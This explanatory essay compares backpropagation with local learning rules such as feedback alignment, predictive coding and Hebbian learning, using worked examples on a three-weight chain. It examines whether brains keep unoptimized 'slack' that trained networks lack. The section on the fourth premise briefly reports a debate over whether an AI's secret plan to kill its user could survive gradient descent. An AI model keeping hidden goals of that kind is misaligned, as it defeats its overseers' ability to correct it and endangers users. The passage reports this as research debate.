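# Local learning rules, backpropagation and the unoptimized structure each leaves in a network

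## Credit assignment and what makes a learning rule local

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, and adjustable connections between them. It learns from examples. When its answer to an example is wrong, a learning rule changes the connections to bring the answer closer to the correct one. Backpropagation, the rule behind today's large AI systems, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error. Local learning rules avoid this network-wide calculation and change each connection according to signals available near it. Neuroscientists generally believe that connections between living nerve cells change this way. Researchers disagree about whether the two ways of learning leave the same kind of structure in a network, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a precise definition of "local".

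Each neuron in a network receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and sends on the result, usually after passing it through a nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent trains the network by moving each weight a small step opposite in sign to its rate, so a weight goes down if raising it would raise the loss.

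Those rates are hard to find for weights far from the output. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each connection contributed to an error, and so what to change. *Learning Without Feedback*, a paper on simplified training methods, traces the term to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in connections that serve speech, vision or the association between them, and the parent's correction does not indicate which. The distance between a connection and the action it affects makes the problem harder. Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, point out that if a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) were the size of a fist, the violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles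 away.

### Backpropagation on a chain of three weights

Three weights in a row are enough to show how backpropagation works. The input x passes through w1 to give h1, h1 passes through w2 to give h2, and h2 passes through w3 to give the output y. There are no nonlinear functions, so

y = w3 · w2 · w1 · x

Let x = 1, w1 = 1 and w2 = w3 = 0.5. Then h1 = 1, h2 = 0.5 and y = 0.25. Suppose the correct answer, the target, is −0.75. The loss, defined as ½(y − target)², is ½ · 1² = 0.5.

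Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input. The loss changes with y at the rate y − target = 1, which is the error, e. Since w3 multiplies h2, the gradient for w3 is e · h2 = 0.5. A change in h2 reaches the output through w3, so the loss changes with h2 at the rate w3 · e = 0.5, and multiplying this by h1 gives a gradient of 0.5 for w2. Similarly, the loss changes with h1 at the rate w2 · 0.5 = 0.25, and multiplying this by x gives a gradient of 0.25 for w1.

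All three rates are positive, so all three weights should fall. A step of one tenth of the gradient lowers them to 0.975, 0.45 and 0.45, which reduces the output from 0.25 to about 0.197 and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.449. The calculation is the same in a network with many neurons per layer, except that a neuron's error is the sum of the errors of all the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and that sum is then multiplied by the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. A weight's rate is always the activity of the neuron it comes from multiplied by the error at the neuron it goes to.

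Written out in full, the rate for w1 is

(y − target) · w3 · w2 · x

and w2 and w3 both stand in it. These weights lie elsewhere in the network. To see that w1 really needs them, change w3 to −0.5 and move the target to −1.25. The output is now −0.25 and the error is still exactly 1. At w1 nothing has changed either: its input is 1, its output is 1 and its own value is 1. Yet its rate has gone from 0.25 to −0.25, so the weight that should have fallen should now rise. No formula that takes in only the signals at w1, even with the error broadcast to it from the output, can give the right answer in both cases. That is the sense in which the computation is not local.

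### Why neuroscientists doubted that brains could do it

Backpropagation became popular in 1986, and objections soon followed. In 1989 Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*).

The best-known difficulty is *weight transport*, a term from the theorist Stephen Grossberg. On the chain, the error travelling back from y to h2 had to be multiplied by w3, the same weight that multiplied the forward signal. A computer can read w3 from memory again, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return over other synapses with matching strengths. Crick worried that information would have to travel quickly back along the nerve fibre itself. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues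 (2016) note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that such backward transport exists in nerve cells but is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Whittington and Bogacz report that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. Even where a return connection exists, it would carry the wrong error if its strength did not match.

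Timing is a separate problem. Backpropagation runs in two phases, forward to get an answer and backward to pass the errors. The backward phase uses h1 and h2, so something has to store them in the meantime. Ororbia (2023) adds in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of alternatives to backpropagation, that w1 cannot change until every later layer has finished both phases. He sees no sign that the brain has the external clock this schedule would need.

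Another difficulty is that the error signal must be positive for some neurons and negative for others, but a nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, consider this one of the weaker objections. They take more seriously the objection that errors in backpropagation must travel without changing the activities they refer to, so w3 · e must reach h2 and leave h2 unchanged. Known feedback connections in the cortex, however, do influence the activity of the cells they reach.

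These objections apply to the textbook procedure, but a brain might still get the same gradient some other way. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model in which dedicated neurons represent the errors, and each synapse changes by the product of an error on its receiving side and the firing rate on its sending side. If the neurons respond almost instantly and the connections within each small circuit have ideal values, the model reproduces the structure of backpropagation exactly.

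### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues avoided weight transport with a much cruder method, which they called *feedback alignment*. They sent the errors back through fixed random weights, and the network still learned.

The chain shows why it can work. Suppose the error returns from y to h2 through a fixed number b = −0.5 instead of through w3, and w1 is held still for simplicity. The last weight, w3, is next to the output and needs no feedback path, so it falls as before. But the signal that reaches h2 is now −0.5 instead of the 0.5 that backpropagation would send, so w2 rises when it should fall. At the start, the two changes cancel and the loss stays the same. But as w2 grows, h2 grows too, which makes w3 fall faster relative to the remaining error. Eventually w3 becomes negative. It then has the same sign as b, so the feedback changes w2 in the direction that reduces the error.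 With small steps, the error reaches zero at about w2 = 1.18 and w3 = −0.64.

In larger networks the same thing happens to whole weight matrices. The random backward weights affect the updates to the early forward weights, which then shape the later ones. The teaching signal needs to be, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send, although fast learning needs closer agreement. In the experiments the angle began near 90 degrees and shrank, but never reached zero. On a standard test of handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate was still only 2.4% after the experimenters removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections at random.

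Bartunov and colleagues found that variants of feedback alignment did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that are harder to classify than digits. Feedback alignment also still needs a separate pathway for signed errors. More recent work makes the backward weights learn as well. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) use a rule that weakens a synapse when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens it when the order is reversed. When two neurons connect in both directions and fire with some randomness, the stronger connection affects spike timing in a way that both synapses can detect, and the rule drives the two strengths together. If only the backward synapse follows the rule, its strength comes to match that of the forward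 one. The method performed competitively in deep networks on standard image tasks. Weight transport now looks like a solvable engineering problem, but these results don't show that the cortex solves it.

### What counts as local

Baldi and Sadowski argue that a model must define which variables are local before specifying how the learning rule combines them. Their test case is backpropagation, in which the weight change is the product of the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error. The rule is local if the error counts as a variable available at the receiving neuron, and nonlocal otherwise. That depends on how the error reaches the neuron, which the formula doesn't specify.

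A workable definition of a *local update* is a change to a connection's weight computed only from signals present at that connection, possibly with one signal broadcast to all connections. Under this definition, textbook backpropagation is not local, but feedback alignment is once its feedback wires are in place, because the error physically arrives at the neuron and no wire has to copy a distant weight.

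Some writers use "local" more loosely. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) distinguishes locality between layers, where no gradient crosses between layers, from locality within a sample, where the update for one example uses nothing computed from other examples. A method can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that the information needed to update a synapse is available at that synapse.

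Strictly local learning rules can still involve a lot of communication. Baldi and Sadowski argue that stacked layers which learn only from their own activities can form interesting features, but cannot learn complex input-output functions, even if the top layer has access to the targets. Information about the target has to reach the deep layers. *SpatialPC* (2026) gives a lower bound on how long this takes when each unit can exchange signals only with its neighbours. The proof uses a second target, equally far from the output on the other side. On the chain, changing the target from −0.75 to 1.25 makes the error −1 and reverses the sign of every rate in the gradient. Until some information about the target reaches w1, a rule operating there cannot determine whether w1 should rise or fall. For circuits of N units laid out in d-dimensional space, the number of rounds of communication must grow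 at least in proportion to the d-th root of N. The bound does not cover whether the information is accurate when it arrives.

### Local updates and local objectives

A rule with a local update can still follow the gradient of the whole network's loss. Suppose some mechanism delivers an error of 0.5 to h2 and 0.25 to h1. Multiplying the error on one side of each weight by the activity on the other then gives exactly the same three weight changes as backpropagation. A network trained this way and one trained by backpropagation would stay identical throughout training if they started from the same weights and saw the same examples.

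Alternatively, a rule can have a *local objective*, a goal set for one layer or neuron, which may differ from the goal of the whole network. For example, w1 could be trained to make h1 as large as possible. This update is local because it needs only x. It raises w1, whereas backpropagation would lower it. Optimizing the local objective more precisely would not remove this conflict.

This distinction affects a network's internal structure more than the distance its signals travel does. If local learning leaves structure that backpropagation would have changed, the cause has to be either an objective that differs from the global loss or an update that follows the global gradient imperfectly, since locality alone is not enough.

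*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys learning rules and records separately how each rule's update relates to the gradient, how far the information it uses travels and where its objective comes from. The four main families of local rules are classified on these three questions as follows, with backpropagation and feedback alignment for comparison.

| Learning rule | Signals behind a weight change | What the change follows |
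|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Errors returned through the forward weights | The gradient of the global loss, exactly |
| Feedback alignment | Errors returned through fixed random weights | The gradient of the global loss, roughly |
| Hebbian learning | Activities of the two neurons that the weight joins | No global loss; at most a local objective |
| Forward-forward algorithm | Activities within one layer | The gradient of that layer's own objective |
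| Predictive coding | Activities and prediction errors beside the weight, after the network settles | The gradient of the global loss, exactly only under special conditions |
| Equilibrium propagation | Activities beside the weight in two settled states | The gradient of the global loss, exactly only in the limit of a very weak pull towards the target |

The forward-forward algorithm is the clearest case of a local objective. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, observe that when all its layers learn at once, their combined update is not the gradient of any global objective. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, by contrast, can follow the gradient of a global loss. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, show that both match backpropagation when the target disturbs the network's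 settled activity only infinitesimally. With a larger disturbance the match gets worse, and the updates are still related to the loss but no longer follow its gradient.

The way a rule is implemented can also change which group it belongs to. Predictive coding needs repeated rounds of settling to carry the error inwards, but some versions skip them to save computing time. Wu and colleagues class one such version with the methods that give each layer its own objective. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) goes in the other direction, starting with a separate loss for each layer and adjusting the loss formulas until the resulting updates together serve a global objective. So far the method has done this on minimal problems of classification, reconstruction and self-supervised learning (learning from data without labels).

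## The argument that the brain's learning leaves slack and backpropagation does not

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether people can trust what language models report about their own inner workings, a commenter called orthonormal argued that a brain can keep an inefficient way of thinking for a lifetime if the pattern lies far back on the causal path to the errors it helps cause and those errors are only occasional. Under backpropagation, the commenter argued, such a pattern should not last, because each time the error occurs, training adjusts everything earlier on that path that contributed to it.

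The commenter calls this leeway *slack*. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) credits the term to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and defines it as the absence of competition. It adds that a species improves fastest with a balance of competition and slack. In a mind, learning plays the role of competition, and slack is any internal structure that learning has not shaped to serve the task.

### A joke that falls flat

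Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, restated the claim to check that he had understood it. He supposed that beliefs and desires combine into intentions, which cause actions. When training penalizes a language model for an action, backpropagation goes through the whole network and weakens the beliefs and desires behind that action. If orthonormal is right, a person who gets frowns for a joke that seemed harmless learns something shallower, because only some of the beliefs and desires that led to the joke change.

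Suppose the person wanted to seem clever, believed that these colleagues enjoy teasing, and so decided to tease one of them about a haircut. The frowns may be enough to put the person off haircut jokes. After a few more jokes went badly, the person might stop believing that the colleagues enjoy teasing. The wish to seem clever, which will cause other blunders later, might never change. Backpropagation would slightly adjust the wish, the belief and the decision after the first frown.

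Kokotajlo then asked how, on this view, people learn anything deep. He reasoned that rewards and punishments must eventually change deep beliefs and desires, or these would stay the same for a person's whole life.

### How a correction would spread

In reply, orthonormal described a mechanism in which a neuron's update depends only on signals from neurons one step away, or perhaps a few steps, but certainly not twenty. The nearer neurons *screen off* the farther ones, so once the nearer neurons' signals are fixed, the farther ones don't affect how the neuron changes. Neighbouring neurons therefore settle into an approximate local equilibrium, in which their errors in predicting one another are small on average. When a larger error disturbs this equilibrium, the nearest neurons adjust first. If the error happens again, the nearest neurons adjust a little more, and the next-nearest adjust to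 the new signals from them. With enough repetitions, the change spreads outward.

The argument came without numbers, but a toy example shows what it implies. The example has a row of neurons, numbered outward from the error. Each starts at 0 and must reach 1 for the correction to be complete. Every time the error occurs, the first neuron moves halfway to 1, and each of the others moves halfway to the value that its neighbour closer to the error had just before.

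| Times the error has occurred | First neuron | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.063 |

The twentieth neuron does not move until the twentieth occurrence, when it moves by about one millionth, and it gets halfway at the thirty-ninth. The correction still arrives, but it takes many occurrences. Kokotajlo likewise concluded from orthonormal's description that the deep layers of the brain still learn, but more slowly and from more data. He doubted that this fits the facts, since people seem to need less data than language models do.

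For a pattern to survive a whole lifetime, something else has to limit the correction. Suppose that between one occurrence of the error and the next, ordinary experience, for which the old pattern works well enough, undoes nine tenths of every neuron's change. Then however many times the error occurs, the first neuron never gets past about 0.53, the second past 0.028 or the third past 0.0015. Each step outward divides the correction by 19, so the twentieth neuron barely changes. In this version, the correction depends on how often the errors come compared with everything else the neurons are learning from, and hardly at all on the total number of errors. This fits orthonormal's remark that only errors that are frequent enough set off a cascade.

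An important event can still change distant parts of the brain even if it happens only once, orthonormal suggested, because attention keeps it active long enough for memory to store the gist, and later recall spreads the change to other areas. In the toy example, each recall would count as another occurrence. The argument therefore applies to errors that are both rare and unremarkable. The joke is not an ideal example, because the person might wince at the memory of those frowns for a week. A small misjudgement that the person barely notices would fit better.

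### Far from the error or far from the senses

In the first comment, orthonormal places slack far upstream of prediction errors, but the later explanation places it far from sensory stimuli. Both descriptions can refer to the same place. If the error is a failure to predict sensory input, it registers near the senses, and the brain's more abstract patterns are far from both the error and the senses.

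In the three-weight chain of the previous section, however, the two measures rank the weights in opposite orders. The weight w1 is nearest the input and farthest from the error, and w3 is the reverse. The same is true of a language model's layers, since text enters at the first layer and the error is computed after the last. One measure would therefore put the slack in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

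Corrections start at the error, so the mechanism can leave slack only at a distance from it. This makes it unclear which human thoughts have slack. A desire may be far from the senses but close to the circuits that register disapproval. The exchange did not settle how far desires, or a person's picture of themselves, are from the errors that could correct them.

### The five premises

The following is a reconstruction. The commenter made these points over several replies and did not number them.

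1. Learning in the brain changes each neuron according to signals from one or a few steps away.
2. So rare, low-salience errors never correct patterns far upstream of them.
3. Backpropagation corrects everything that contributed to an error, every time the error occurs.
4. So brains hold much unoptimized structure, and trained networks hold little.
5. So intuitions that people have formed on human minds mislead them about what happens inside an AI, above all when the AI reports on itself.

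Only premises 1 and 3 describe the learning rules themselves. The other premises are also inferences from earlier ones, so they could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

### What would refute each premise

**Premise 1.** Screening off also happens in backpropagation, so it does not by itself distinguish the brain from backpropagation. On the chain, w2 and the error at h2 are enough to calculate the error at h1, without w3 or the output. The error still reaches w1 because each stage passes it on during the same event, without waiting for the mistake to happen again. The premise therefore has to mean that brains lack such a relay, or that it fails after a few steps.

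Evidence that a synapse many steps from an error promptly receives a signal about its own share of that error would refute the argument. A reward signal broadcast to the whole brain would be a weaker counterexample because it would reach distant synapses but be the same for all of them. Evidence that synapses use only local signals would not be enough to defend the argument, since the cortical error-neuron model in the previous section uses only local signals and can still reproduce backpropagation. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the incompatibility of backpropagation with brain biology as a persistent belief that longstanding proposals contradict.

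The direct test of **Premise 2** is to look for lasting changes many steps away from a rare error that the person or animal hardly noticed. The premise would also fail if the errors that bear on deep patterns turned out to be common. For example, a wish to seem clever affects thousands of remarks. Each kind of blunder may be rare, but if the blunders all tend to weaken that wish, their effects could add up.

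**Premise 3.** A weight that helped to cause an error but received no push from it would be a counterexample, as would a weight whose pushes from different training examples cancel out. "Corrects" is also a strong word for what backpropagation does. On the chain, the first step removed only about a tenth of the loss, so a mistake that occurs once in training may leave most of its cause in place. The premise can apply only while the weights are changing, so it doesn't cover mistakes a language model makes in use if its weights are fixed by then.

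**Premise 4** compares trained networks with brains, so refuting it takes evidence about both, showing either that trained networks hold a lot of structure that training never shaped or that brains hold little. An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to establish the claim about brains. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* that an AI's secret plan to kill its user could not survive training, because gradient descent would take apart the circuitry behind the plan and rebuild it into something that improves performance. Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that this does not hold for people, because a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it even after millions of thoughts.

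In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how anyone knows that it isn't doing so. Her second question also applies to orthonormal's argument. The fact that a desire has lasted doesn't show that learning didn't affect it. The desire may have changed a good deal, or lasted because it is useful.

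Pope and Belrose also make a stronger claim than premise 3. A desire that never affects behaviour contributes to no error, so a rule that adjusts only what contributes to error would not target it. Pope and Belrose think gradient descent would remove the circuitry anyway, because it could put the same neurons to better use. Premise 4 depends on something like this being true, or on idle structure being scarce in trained networks for some other reason.

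Even if Byrnes is right about secret desires, the cause may be a poor teaching signal rather than distance. He guesses that the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate of future reward when a later estimate differs from it. He considers this a much cruder tool than gradient descent. If so, brains could have slack even in neurons right next to where the signal arrives, and an artificial system that learned its desires in the same way might have slack too.

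Evolution also shapes the brain, so a drive that experience has never altered may still be well adapted. Byrnes credits evolution, more than parents and society, with people's tendency to grow up reasonably kind. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange suggested that limiting how far updates spread helps a learner keep old knowledge, in which case leaving some patterns alone would be useful. Whether such patterns count as "unoptimized" depends on whether the word means unchanged by learning or poorly adapted.

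**Premise 5.** The conclusion would be refuted if people who reason from human psychology could predict a trained network's internal workings well, including those behind its reports about itself. It would also be refuted if slack made little difference to how a mind represents the world or itself. Thane Ruthenis, who also took part in the exchange, expected slack to hold mostly noise rather than accurate self-knowledge.

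The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to slack. In an earlier discussion of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, orthonormal argued that such models would be very alien inside because they learn to imitate people. Two humans resemble each other because they have similar brains and learn to succeed in the same environment. A harmless species that mimics a poisonous one resembles it in some ways, but has evolved under different pressures. GPT-3 probably differs from people in its architecture, and it learned to predict their text instead of living as they do. This argument depends on the model's task and architecture, so it would hold even if brains and language models corrected their errors in the same way.

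## Five meanings of "unoptimized"

Learning can leave a pattern unchanged either because no correction reaches it or because the pattern doesn't affect the loss. Both kinds of pattern are "unoptimized", but backpropagation prevents only the first. The argument about brains and trained networks therefore depends on which meaning it uses.

Let L be a network's loss averaged over all its training inputs, and let g be the rate at which L changes with a weight w. Let u be the average change a learning rule makes to w over the same inputs. Gradient descent with backpropagation gives u = −ηg, where η is the learning rate (0.1 on the three-weight chain). Slack can take five forms.

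| Sense | Condition | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpressed | g is not zero, but u is zero or has the sign that raises L | A different learning rule |
| Delayed | u has the sign that lowers L, but is smaller than backpropagation's update by a factor that shrinks with distance from the error | More repetitions |
| Rare | w matters on so few inputs that g, an average over all inputs, is tiny | More inputs of that kind |
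| Indifferent | L stays the same as w changes, alone or together with other weights | A different loss or different data |
| Trapped | g is zero, but a quite different set of weights would give a lower L | A large change, or a different starting point |

For a pattern made of many weights, g and u are lists of numbers. The pattern is unpressed if u is zero or points at least 90 degrees away from the direction gradient descent would take.

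### Unpressed and delayed weights

A rule that only makes h1 as large as possible leaves w1 unpressed, because it raises w1 when w1 should fall. A weight can also be unpressed temporarily. In the feedback alignment example, w2 moved the wrong way until w3 changed sign, and then moved the right way. A weight stays unpressed if the rule stops changing it while g is not zero, which can happen when a layer has satisfied its own local objective.

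A weight is delayed only if its update is smaller than its own gradient would produce. On the chain, w1 has half the gradient of w2 because a small change in w1 affects the output half as much as the same change in w2, so the smaller gradient does not make w1 delayed. A delayed weight still stops changing only where g is zero, so with enough repetitions it stops contributing to any error that a small change could reduce.

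### An error on one input in a thousand

Suppose the input from the original example, x = 1 with a target of −0.75, turns up once in every 1,000 examples, and the other 999 do not involve w1. Each time the error occurs, w1 falls by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Averaged over all the examples, that is 0.000025 per example. At a constant gradient, a change of 1 therefore takes 40 errors, or 40,000 examples. (The gradient actually shrinks as the error does. With w2 and w3 fixed, the change takes about 46,000 examples.)

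If the signal also falls tenfold with each layer it crosses, w3 gets the full signal, w2 a tenth and w1 a hundredth, so the same change in w1 takes 4 million examples. Rarity slows learning a thousandfold under either rule, and delay accounts for only the further factor of 100.

Rarity can have a large effect in language models trained with ordinary backpropagation. Their input is text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own set of input weights, called an embedding. An embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TIDE* that in training on 200 billion tokens, the rarest token in their example gets about 1,660 updates and a very common one about 1.66 billion. They find that the embeddings of rare tokens remain undertrained.

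The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can lessen this. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that plain gradient descent performs poorly on the uneven word frequencies of natural language as the vocabulary grows. It cites evidence that Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, overcomes much of the difficulty.

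### When common inputs need the same weight

The calculation so far gave w1 only one job. Suppose instead that the other 999 inputs are x = −1 with a target of −0.25, which the chain already gets right. Any fall in w1 now causes an error on all of them. With w2 and w3 fixed, the common inputs pull w1 towards 1, and the rare input pulls it towards −3, where its own answer would be correct. Each pull is proportional to the distance left to go, so w1 settles at the weighted average:

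0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−3) = 0.996

w1 stays there however long training continues, so the rare input gets an output of 0.249 instead of −0.75. But w1 is fully optimized for the average loss, because g is now zero. The error on the rare input remains because the same weight has to fit the other 999 inputs.

Delay would not change this result. If every signal reached w1 at a hundredth of its strength, both pulls would weaken equally, and w1 would still approach 0.996, but more slowly. Delay leaves lasting slack only if corrections fade with distance more than the opposing influences do. This happened in the row of neurons in the previous section, where the correction weakened at each step but the opposing effect of ordinary experience did not.

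A larger network could give the rare input its own route, but that uses up capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tested this by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Above 30%, its recall began to climb. Halving the biographies' share of the data more than doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy.

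Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. With limited capacity, it reaches the lowest average loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of space. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, storing other data in the same space reduces the loss more. Larger models learned the biographies at smaller shares. So even in a network trained by backpropagation, a rare error can leave almost no lasting change after thousands of repetitions.

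### Changes that leave the loss the same

If w2 doubles and w3 halves, the chain still computes the same function. The loss is therefore constant along a whole curve of weight settings, so it gives no basis for choosing one point on the curve over another. Mathematicians call this *degeneracy*. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, the best settings of a degenerate network form a curve or a surface instead of a single point.

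Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give a test for smooth families of changes like this one. The loss stays constant if and only if the direction of change is perpendicular to the gradient at every point. On the chain, the gradients for w1, w2 and w3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Raising w2 and lowering w3 in proportion to their sizes is a step in the direction (0, 0.5, −0.5). Multiplying each entry of this direction by the matching gradient and adding the results gives 0 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the step is perpendicular to the gradient.

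Gradient descent never steps in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, and this can preserve arbitrary features of the starting weights. With very small steps on the chain, the difference w1² − w2² stays at its initial value of 0.75 throughout training, however much both weights change. With steps of ordinary size, the difference drifts slightly and is 0.748 after the first step. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys such conserved quantities in linear networks, which, like the chain, have no nonlinear functions. Some flat directions produce no conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar identify four independent flat directions but only three conserved quantities in a two-layer linear network with two neurons per layer.

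Larger networks have many flat directions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list the common ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't affect the output. Neither do matched changes to some of the weights in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Whether a weight affects the loss can also depend on the values of other weights. Levine uses the loss a²b² as an example. If a is zero, b can take any value without changing the loss, but once a moves away from zero, b affects the loss again. In the same way, nothing corrects the weights inside a circuit whose output connection is zero until that connection grows.

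Indifference is a stricter condition than having a small effect. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) distinguishes "sloppy" directions, along which changing the weights has little effect on a network's predictions, from "dead" ones, along which the effect vanishes as the network approaches an exact fit. A pattern that matters on one input in a million is sloppy, and enough training can still change it.

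Whether a difference between networks affects the loss also depends on the data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained three networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three had a low loss on the smallest set, of 600 images, but only the one trained on all 60,000 had a low loss on the full set.

Changing the loss can have a similar effect. Developers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, and Wendin and Altafini show that this penalty pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. On the chain, this pull makes the leftover difference of 0.75 fade. Backpropagation removes this accidental difference only because the penalty makes the loss depend on it.

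### Stuck with something worse

If training on the original example continues past the first step, the three-weight chain gets stuck. Because w2 and w3 start equal, backpropagation changes them equally, so their product can never be negative. The output can therefore reach −0.75 only if w1 becomes negative, but with small steps w1² − w2² stays at 0.75, which keeps w1 above 0.86. Instead, w2 and w3 shrink towards zero, and the output stalls at 0. Every component of the gradient has w2 or w3 as a factor, so the whole gradient vanishes while the error is still 0.75. Weights of 1.18, 0.80 and −0.79 would give an output of almost exactly −0.75.

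This trap is a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Starting w3 at 0.49 instead of 0.5 avoids it, and training then leads to the better weights. Feedback alignment also avoided it in the earlier example, because its wrong first change to w2 made w2 and w3 unequal. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, every point with zero gradient in a linear network is either a saddle point or has the lowest possible loss.

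Networks with nonlinear functions can get stuck more firmly, in a *local minimum*, where no small change lowers the loss. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied networks learning to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. When the learner had exactly as many neurons as the teacher, it often stopped with some neurons' weight vectors pointing roughly opposite to the teacher's. The other neurons had adjusted to compensate, which cancelled the gradient that would have turned the wrong ones round. With a teacher of 17 neurons, giving the learner two extra made this outcome much rarer.

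Adding neurons does not always remove bad local minima. For one class of networks, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that a bad local minimum exists at every width from three neurons up. The proof splits one neuron into several that point in the same direction and divide its outgoing weight among them. The wider network is still at a bad local minimum, and its loss is the same however the copies divide that weight.

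A lower training loss is not always an improvement. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compared ordinary gradient descent on small batches of examples with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. The second method found deeper minima that gradient descent did not reach, but it did worse on new images when it fitted the training images that closely. "Trapped" here means only that training missed a lower value of L, and L may not be the best measure of what people want from the network.

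### Four hard cases

A harmless superstition is indifferent. Suppose someone taps the door frame before every journey. If the tap affects nothing the loss measures, backpropagation would leave it alone too. In practice the tap probably wastes a second each time, which gives it a small gradient. The gradient is also nonzero if a small change would put the superstition's neurons to better use, as Pope and Belrose expected for secret plans. If only a large reorganization would help, the superstition is trapped.

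A habit may cause harm only once a year, and that harm may also be delayed. If correcting the habit takes 40 errors, as on the chain, a person learning by backpropagation would need 40 years. With the hundredfold delay, correction would take 4,000 years, far longer than a lifetime. A larger learning rate could shorten both times, and a habit that is useful on the other 364 days might survive with or without the delay.

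When two circuits do the same job, how they divide it does not affect the loss. If a network's output is (a + b) · x, for example, the loss depends only on the sum of a and b. Backpropagation changes both by the same amount at every step, so if a starts 0.8 above b, it stays 0.8 above b throughout training. The redundancy is harmless unless one circuit fails or the network receives an input on which the two give different answers. How common such redundancy is in real networks has to be measured.

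A clumsy method that works, such as adding by counting on fingers, is harder to classify. If the method is slow and the loss includes time, a child may be stuck with finger-counting because a faster method could be worse while the child is still learning it. If the loss counts only right answers and both methods always give them, neither is better by that measure, and finger-counting is unoptimized only by some other standard, such as effort.

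### Which senses the argument needs

With backpropagation, u is −ηg by definition, so a weight cannot be unpressed or delayed. It can still be rare, indifferent or trapped, as the chain was. A local rule might leave more or less of these three kinds of slack than backpropagation does, but finding them in a brain would not show that the brain's learning rule caused them.

This matters most for the second premise of orthonormal's argument, that rare, low-salience errors never correct patterns far upstream. That claim depends heavily on rarity, which slows backpropagation as well. Distance could be what separates the brain's rule from backpropagation. The brain's rule might send distant synapses no useful correction, which would leave them unpressed, or a correction that is much too weak, which would leave them delayed, as in the gradual cascade that orthonormal describes.

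The argument therefore needs evidence that some synapses contribute to an error but get too little or no correction for it. Useless habits, duplicate circuits and awkward methods that last a lifetime are not enough, because backpropagation can leave all of them in place.

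## Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning offers the clearest cases of connections that contribute to an error but get no correction for it, because its basic rule contains no error signal. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them becomes more effective. Baldi and Sadowski point out that his book contains no equations. Later researchers wrote the idea as

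Δw = η · x · y

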